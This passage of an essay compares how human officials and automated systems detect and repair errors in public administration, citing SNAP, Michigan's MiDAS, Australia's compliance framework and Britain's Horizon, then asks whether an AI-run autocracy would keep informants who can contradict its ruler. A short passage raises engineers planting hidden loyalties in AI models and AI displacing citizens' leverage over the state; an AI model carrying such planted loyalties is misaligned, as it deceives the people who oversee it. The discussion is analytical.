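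A program would give the same applicant the same answer every time, though it could be the wrong one. If the Miami court replaced all its judges with copies of the strict one, the disagreement would disappear and many more applicants would be wrongly refused. Nobody could then discover the problem by comparing judges, as the three professors did.

Automation has a clearer advantage once somebody has found a fault. An automated office can keep the data behind each decision and the version of the program that made it. Staff can correct the program, rerun the old cases and list everyone whose result changes, and every later case will follow the corrected rule. If a judge was unfair, the court has to rehear the old cases one by one. An office that corrects a rule for 200 caseworkers has to retrain them all, and some will keep applying the old one.

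### How American food assistance measures its errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 40 million Americans buy food. State caseworkers collect the facts and computers do much of the arithmetic, so the system is not purely human, but it measures its own errors unusually well. Every month, state reviewers draw a random sample of households, interview them and check their income and housing costs against outside evidence. Federal reviewers then recheck part of the sample.

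The US Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme, publishes the result as a payment error rate. The rate was 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion, in the 2025 fiscal year (USDA 2026), down from 10.93 per cent the year before but above the 6 per cent threshold set by Congress. USDA (2025) cautioned that the rate does not measure fraud.

The error rate counts money rather than the share of decisions that were wrong. Suppose two households are each due $400, and one gets $480 and the other $320. The programme has spent the right total, but each household counts as an $80 error, so the rate is 20 per cent. The rate covers only households that receive benefits, while wrongful refusals fall under a separate review.

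The system detects errors thoroughly but slowly. A mistake that began in October 2024 appeared in the national rate 20 months later, although states see the results of their own reviews sooner. The figures also depend on honest reviewers. In 2015 the department's auditors reported that states were concealing errors, sometimes on the advice of consultants they had hired to lower their rates. The department found problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and published no national rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66 per cent for 2014 and 6.3 per cent for 2017, after the department tightened the reviews. Some of the increase may be real, but the earlier figure was probably too low.

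States will soon have more incentive to hide errors. Those with SNAP payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of their residents' benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Nebraska's rate is 5.9 per cent, and Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* counts it among only ten states under 6. But a state's rate comes from a sample of roughly a thousand households, so a different sample could easily have put Nebraska above the threshold. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly.

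### Michigan's fraud detector

Few automated systems have a published error rate like SNAP's, so most of what is known about their mistakes comes from scandals. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. For almost two years MiDAS made fraud findings without active human oversight. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state's first review covered 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent.

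Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* traces many of the false findings to a fault in importing data. MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. The records came from the Detroit Free Press, which obtained them under freedom of information law.

The agency's own files showed that fraud findings survived only 8 per cent of appeals, which was a strong warning. But too few people could appeal, and the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, with exposing the system's flaws. A later governor put him in charge of the agency.

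Repair took much longer than the fault had lasted. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that it owed refunds in 13 per cent of the cases it had reversed, since it had often collected nothing from the others (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*). It had paid out $20.8 million by that August, Deadline Detroit reports. The state was still compensating people in 2022 and did not hire a company to replace MiDAS until that year, according to Bridge Michigan.

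### A change in the law that never reached the computer

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly fail to meet requirements such as attending appointments. Those who failed a third time in its final stage lost their benefit for at least four weeks. Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose this penalty if they found no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate.

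The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the software was left unchanged after "must" was removed from the law. The program still cancelled a payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The employment department's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team knew what the new wording meant. Services Australia, which imposed the penalties, asked about the change but raised no further concerns after the department replied that it didn't expect any change in practice.

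Both agencies had quality checks, but the staff who ran them shared the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. Nobody noticed the fault until September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, and 45 more people lost payments automatically after that.

The final count was 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. All were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion, but some might have had the same outcome if someone had. The department recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds, where it judged that a lawful decision would have left the payment in place. It first wrote to those affected in June 2025, more than three years after the first unlawful cancellation. By December it had repaid 604 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness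 in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

This case also shows a limit of replaying old decisions. The department could use the logs to find everyone affected, but the logs did not contain the personal circumstances that the official should have considered. The Ombudsman considered it unfair that some job seekers had to supply evidence about events three years earlier.

### Contracts, post offices and childcare

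In March 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump had set up to cut spending, wrote a tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code. The tool gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked it, among other things, what the contract was worth. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the repeated figure, and the correct values were in public databases.

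The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, said that the department's staff later corrected the values and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The tool listed more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, but could not establish whether the tool was the reason. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, points out that the department had not disclosed that AI was helping to choose which contracts to cancel. A company that lost its contract would therefore not have known to question the software.

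Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees already knew it could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters began complaining almost at once. The Post Office insisted that the data were accurate, made postmasters repay the supposed losses and prosecuted many of them. Hundreds of people were wrongly convicted. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu held most of the evidence.

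Seven postmasters told their stories to a trade magazine in 2009, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. About 555 later sued, and the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting them before they won in 2019. By the end of September 2026, compensation had reached £1.73 billion for more than 14,000 claimants, with 87 per cent of claims settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

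The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was only partly a failure of automation. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose claims for checking, and a parent's lack of Dutch nationality could raise the risk score. Officials, however, demanded a whole year's benefit back over small mistakes such as a missing signature, and the highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised the authority that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not follow her advice. The government resigned after a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020.

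| System | Share of decisions that were wrong | How long it went on | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | 93% of the first 22,427 fraud findings reviewed | 22 months | Claimants' advocates, appeals and the press |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No reliable overall figure | More than ten years, until 2019 | A parents' lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | All 985 unlawful, about two thirds with the wrong result | 27 months | Outside lawyers advising on another matter |
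| Veterans Affairs contract tool, US | About 1,100 contracts misvalued; share of wrong cancellations unknown | Under three months before publication | Journalists with a copy of the code |
| Horizon, UK | Unknown | About 20 years | Postmasters, the trade press and the High Court |

### What the scandals leave out

The table lists only systems that somebody exposed, which makes automation look worse than it is. Each year a program raises the pensions and benefits of about 70 million Americans in line with inflation, and there is no inquiry into it because it generally works. Faults that agencies find themselves also rarely become scandals. In April 2020, the Australian department's own IT staff found that the compliance system was keeping people in its final stage for too long. The fault affected an estimated 1,165 job seekers and received far less attention than the systems in the table.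 The fact that outsiders exposed all five systems is therefore unsurprising and does not prove that agencies never catch their own mistakes.

Tables of detection times also omit undiscovered faults, which makes detection look faster than it is. A program that wrongly refuses people who never complain may run for decades without appearing in any table.

Human mistakes escape notice because they are scattered, so each one looks like bad luck. SNAP's errors in a single year were worth several times as much as all of Robodebt's unlawful debts, but they led to little more than a press release. Many of those errors were overpayments, which do much less harm than a false accusation of fraud. But the asylum figures show that human error can be severe as well as common, and three professors needed a large set of court records to reveal it.

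People also played a large part in all five cases. Post Office managers chose to prosecute, Australian officials took ten months to act on a warning, and Dutch officials enforced the repayments. The programs are why so many decisions were wrong at once, but they account for much less of the delay in correcting them.

### Direct comparisons

No published study appears to have given officials and an automated system the same government caseload, with known errors in it, and counted how many each found. The closest comparison comes incidentally from Michigan's review of 62,784 fraud findings. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, reported in 2018 that 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the 22,589 that involved a person. The combined error rate is 70 per cent, which matches the share of cases that Deadline Detroit reports the state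 reversed.

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate, but the state had not divided the cases at random, and staff may have received the ones where fraud was easier to prove. Staff also started from the program's accusations, so automation bias may help explain why they still got 44 per cent wrong.

Comparisons of predictions favour machines over human experts. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. These results cover only accuracy, and a formula that predicts well may still have no way to detect when its predictions become unreliable.

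In a direct test of error detection, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find mistakes in code and compared it with contractors paid to review the same code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The model found more bugs but also reported more that did not exist. Contractors working with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap in bugs found is probably wider now. However, nearly all the evidence needed to review code is on the screen, whereas a reviewer of the warehouse worker's rent claim does not have her payslips.

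A ministry could run the missing experiment comparing AI and human reviewers. It could take 5,000 claims whose facts investigators had established and plant 500 errors, half visible in the file and half that only a conversation with the claimant would reveal. The AI system and the human officials would each check all 5,000 claims, and the ministry would count false alarms as well as errors found. The AI system would very likely do better on the errors visible in the file, but the result for the other 250 is harder to predict.

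### What each does better

Australian data give some idea of how much officials can learn by talking to people. Between April 2022 and July 2024, private employment providers reported 18,170 failures by job seekers in the framework's final stage. Services Australia officials spoke to the job seekers and overturned 27 per cent of these decisions, about 4,900. In the period for which the agency gave reasons, 21 per cent of the reversals were because a medical condition had prevented the person from complying, and another 21 per cent because the person had been confused, for instance about the time or place. Officials also assessed 3,820 people at an earlier stage of the process from July to September 2024, and decided that 51 per cent could not meet the requirements their providers had set, mostly because of information the person had just disclosed.

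Their corrections show that many errors can't be seen in the file but can be found by asking. They don't show that officials are more accurate than programs, because people also made the original decisions. An AI system could make the same phone calls to all 18,170 people without a queue. Some people might tell it more. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, volunteers answered personal questions more openly when they believed a computer, not a person, was interviewing them. But that computer had no power over their income, and nobody has shown whether people would be as open with one that did. Human officials have a similar problem. The Ombudsman noted that the result often depended on how well job seekers could speak up for themselves to an officer they had never dealt with.

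On present evidence, automated systems are better at applying a rule consistently, searching large numbers of files for a pattern and finding everyone affected by a known fault. People who deal with claimants are better at noticing that the file is wrong or that the rule doesn't fit, though this advantage is likely to shrink as AI systems learn to interview people and check documents. Outsiders with a grievance are the most persistent in pursuing an error, but their persistence depends on having something to lose, as the postmasters did.

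Repair time depends mostly on who has the authority to order the repair. With good records, a program can recalculate 964 payments in seconds, but in Australia it could not do so until the head of the department decided to stop the cancellations and pay people back.

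## Whether a ruler would keep sources that can contradict him

In an AI-run state, the ruler would have the authority to order corrections, so a mistake could last as long as he did not want to hear about it. He may lose money, allies or power if his tax office loses revenue, an epidemic spreads or his generals misjudge an enemy. But wrongful debts, refusals and detentions harm only their victims, unless the victims can make him face consequences.

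The benefit office's system wrongly refuses 4,900 people a year and wrongly pays 100. If the benefit is worth 6,000 a year, the wrong payments cost the treasury 600,000 and the wrong refusals save it 29.4 million. A ruler who cared only about money would look hard for the wrong payments and leave the wrong refusals uncorrected.

Hardship among the people refused can still cost the ruler money indirectly. Suppose one in five of them then loses her job for two years, and each would have paid 20,000 a year in tax. The treasury loses 39.2 million, more than it saved through the refusals, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to find the mistaken refusals.

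### Why some dictators tolerate a freer press

In 2009 the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin proposed that a dictator's income affects how much criticism he allows. In their model, as summarised in *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024), a dictator without oil needs his officials to work well, and a fairly free press helps him watch them. But the press also makes revolt easier, because it tells citizens about his failings and about how many others are unhappy. A dictator with oil can rule without being well informed, so he censors. The data fit this model, since more oil goes with less media freedom among dictatorships but not among democracies.

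The ruler in this model allows newspapers because officials shirk and steal. AI officials would do neither, and he could log everything they did, so even a ruler without oil would lose this reason for allowing a press. Newspapers could still report honest mistakes, such as back pay recorded as wages, but he would need some other reason to want to know about them.

### Why frightened rulers choose worse advisers

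Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, try to explain why rulers with ministries of experts still make ruinous decisions. In their model, a ruler is sometimes vulnerable but cannot tell when. He can take burdensome precautions that always save him, or go without them and be ruined only if he is vulnerable. An adviser sees signs of danger, but the opposition may offer him a reward. If the adviser sees danger and reports that all is well, he collects the reward if the ruler falls, but if the danger was not real, the ruler survives and punishes him.

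A more accurate adviser is more dangerous to a ruler because he can be surer that the ruler will fall. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, a loyal adviser earns 1, and a traitor who is caught loses 5. When an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time sees danger, it is real 83 per cent of the time, and he will lie to the ruler for any reward above 2.3. When an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time sees danger, it is real only half the time, and he will lie only for a reward above 7.

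The table's figures are for rewards that average 2, with large ones rare (an exponential distribution), and precautions that reduce the ruler's payoff by 1. The last column adds an adviser who never lies.

| | Able adviser (95% accurate) | Mediocre adviser (80%) | Able adviser who never lies (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ruler falls | 7.1% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Chance that he takes precautions | 16% | 31% | 23% |
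| Average cost to him if falling costs 3 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Average cost to him if falling costs 10 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

A ruler does better with the able human adviser if he could retire quietly (a loss of 3), but with the mediocre one if he expects to be executed (a loss of 10). Repression moves him from the first position to the second. Executing rivals makes a challenge less likely for a while, but whoever eventually overthrows him will fear his return and execute him. The ruler therefore replaces able advisers with loyal ones and makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin call the result "degenerate autocracy".

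Some evidence supports the trade-off between loyalty and competence. *Authoritarian Institutions* cites research showing that Mao purged the most competent members of the elite in the Cultural Revolution. It also cites a study of 12,000 Chinese army appointments, in which loyal officers gained ground over experienced ones when the leadership worried more about threats at home than abroad. Egorov and Sonin call the evidence on Putin's decision to invade Ukraine anecdotal, but it is consistent with the trade-off. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, Egorov says that Putin's economic policies in his first term were relatively sound.

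### What changes when the adviser is an AI system

The adviser in the model lies because he can gain from it, whereas an AI system has no career to advance. If the system is also competent, the ruler gets the outcome in the last column of the table and no longer has to choose between honesty and competence. This is the best reason to think an AI-run autocracy would make fewer of the mistakes that hurt its ruler.

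The opposition could still bribe the people who train and maintain the system. An engineer skilled enough to check a model for hidden loyalties is also skilled enough to plant them, so a frightened ruler would again have to choose between skill and loyalty when hiring engineers. Loyal but mediocre engineers might miss ordinary faults as well as sabotage.

AI would not change how a successor treats a ruler who has killed his rivals. But it would probably make repression more effective, and in the model a ruler has more reason to repress when repression keeps new challengers away.

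Another assumption of the model is that a mistake can bring the ruler down. Suppose an AI security force cut the chance that he is vulnerable from 20 per cent to 1. Even the honest, 95 per cent accurate adviser would be right in only 16 per cent of its warnings. If his loss from falling is 3, his average loss from ignoring a warning is 0.48, which is less than the loss from taking precautions, so he should stop listening. If his loss from falling is 10, he should still listen. More power could therefore reduce a ruler's need for accurate information, contrary to Wintrobe's dilemma.

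### A state that does not need its citizens

The ruler's other reason to correct mistakes is that he depends on the people who suffer from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. States paid for schools and extended the vote partly to get an educated workforce and a willing army. The paper cites "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens, as a warning.

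If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the revenue. In the benefit office, the 39.2 million in lost tax would fall towards zero, because the people refused benefits would have had no jobs to lose, but the 29.4 million saved by refusing them would remain.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual change that needs no coup, and in which elections may continue but matter less. Their argument applies more strongly to a ruler who has seized power and faces no election. The argument is still a forecast, since no state yet supports itself on the output of AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped once AI could replace clerks but not nurses or builders, the ruler would still depend on a large part of the population.

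The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason for more optimism. He argued that a settled ruler, whom he called a "stationary bandit", expects to rob the same people for years and so wants them to prosper. Long-serving dictators have a poor record, which Egorov and Sonin blame partly on their choosing loyal advisers over able ones, and AI might remove that obstacle. But Olson's bandit looks after his subjects because he taxes what they produce, and a ruler who lived on the output of data centres would look after those instead. He would probably know a great deal about electricity, chip supplies and foreign armies, and much less about how much rent his subjects pay.

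### Zero-Covid and its end

China's zero-Covid policy, which used mass testing and lockdowns to stamp out every outbreak, shows how knowledge and motive interact in a state that still needs its workers. Xu points out in *China's Changing COVID-19 Policies* that the policy kept the mainland largely free of the disease for about two years. By 2022 the Omicron variant was spreading too easily for these methods to work.

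The central government could see infections, test results and a weakening economy, and probably the anger too. Patricia Thornton writes that the rising discontent was "neither unforeseen nor unpredictable", while Asia Society's *China's Political-Economy, Foreign and Security Policy* (2023) calls the protests a surprise to the leadership. Both can be true, because a government may know that millions are unhappy without knowing when they will act.

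Beijing also had reasons to continue. Many of the oldest people had poor protection against Omicron, according to Asia Society's *Breaking the Chains*, and a sudden reopening could have killed very many of them. But the government did little to prepare a safer exit, and China Leadership Monitor attributes this mainly to the leaders' overriding wish for a successful party congress that October.

In late November, after a deadly fire in a locked-down apartment building in Xinjiang, people protested in cities across the country, some holding up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government cut compulsory testing, made lockdowns a last resort and stopped requiring people to show a health code in many places. The protests showed that people in different cities would risk protesting at the same time, which could not be learned from infection counts.

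They may not have been decisive. The outbreak was getting worse in the same days, as Haenle (2022), in *China’s Zero COVID Policy Is a Double-Edged Sword*, noted at the time, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Several other explanations compete:

- The Diplomat's *China Exploiting the White Paper Protests to Revoke the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) suggests that leaders wanted the wave of infections over before the national legislature met in March, and had been waiting for a moment to rescue the economy. It still counts the protests as a likely significant contributor.
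- RANE's *What China's Zero COVID U-Turn Means for Xi's Future* (2023) attributes the speed of the change to the death of the former leader Jiang Zemin on 30 November, which could have revived and broadened the protests.
- Xu emphasises shifting class interests.

Beijing has never openly named the protests as a main reason for reversing its COVID policy. Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a Communist Party newspaper, told the South China Morning Post that they had pushed the leadership to move faster. The reopening was already under way before December, according to The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023), so the protests probably did more to speed up the reversal than to cause it.

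An AI-run state would have faced less of this pressure. Lockdowns would do little economic damage if machines did most of the work, and an AI police force might have stopped the crowds from forming. The virus would have spread anyway, so the policy would probably still have failed, but perhaps later. Even in 2022, the authorities detained some protesters while granting much of what they had asked for, as Anastasopoulos and Lian report. People who remember the detentions will be slower to protest against the next mistake.

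### Sources a ruler might accept

Even a ruler who wants to know about some mistakes has to consider what his informants could do to him. Egorov and Sonin observe that relying on someone else's private information amounts to sharing power with that person.

Foreign data are the least risky sources for a ruler to keep. Satellite images, other countries' trade records and foreign newspapers come from people who do not need to please him, although an enemy might try to mislead him. They cover harvests, exports and epidemics fairly well but contain almost nothing about wrongful refusals. Citizens can read them too, but that danger may be smaller than it seems. *Authoritarian Institutions* describes a field experiment that gave people in China access to the uncensored internet. Few looked for extra information on their own, though those who took it in changed their beliefs. A ruler could let his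 own systems read everything while censoring what everyone else reads.

Having people recheck randomly chosen decisions would find mistakes that foreign data miss. Each month the state could draw 500 benefit decisions and have 250 citizens investigate two each, without telling them what the system had decided. If 5 per cent of decisions were wrong, about 24 of the 250 would be given at least one wrong decision, but none of them could tell from two cases how common errors were. Only the ruler's office would know the total. The reviews would not reveal bad rules, because reviewers would apply the existing ones. The ruler could also end the reviews without anyone noticing.

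Rival AI models from separate suppliers would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes and have their own evidence. Politically, they resemble a council of advisers, which Egorov and Sonin consider in an extension of their theoretical model. Advisers who must coordinate to betray the ruler are less likely to try, so he can appoint more competent ones. Two suppliers are likewise safer than one if both would have to corrupt their models for a plot to succeed. The risk grows if the suppliers can switch their models off or publish what they find. A ruler could avoid this by running both models himself, but if he then trained both to suit him, they would grow more alike.

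A legally protected human audit office would help a ruler most in finding mistakes, because its staff could question claimants, visit workplaces and say that a policy was wrong. It would also threaten him most, since officials who can prove him wrong could give his opponents evidence and leadership. He would have trouble setting one up, because a ruler with no courts above him cannot bind himself to leave the auditors alone, and auditors who know this will soften their reports.

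Rulers have sometimes accepted limits on their power in order to win support. In a model by the economist Roger Myerson, also described in *Authoritarian Institutions*, a leader accepts constitutional restrictions because his lieutenants would not otherwise trust him to reward them. A ruler whose lieutenants were AI systems would not need to earn their trust. He might still want auditors, but he could reduce the risk they posed to him by sending them only to power stations, grain stores and army depots, where mistakes would harm him, and not to benefit offices.
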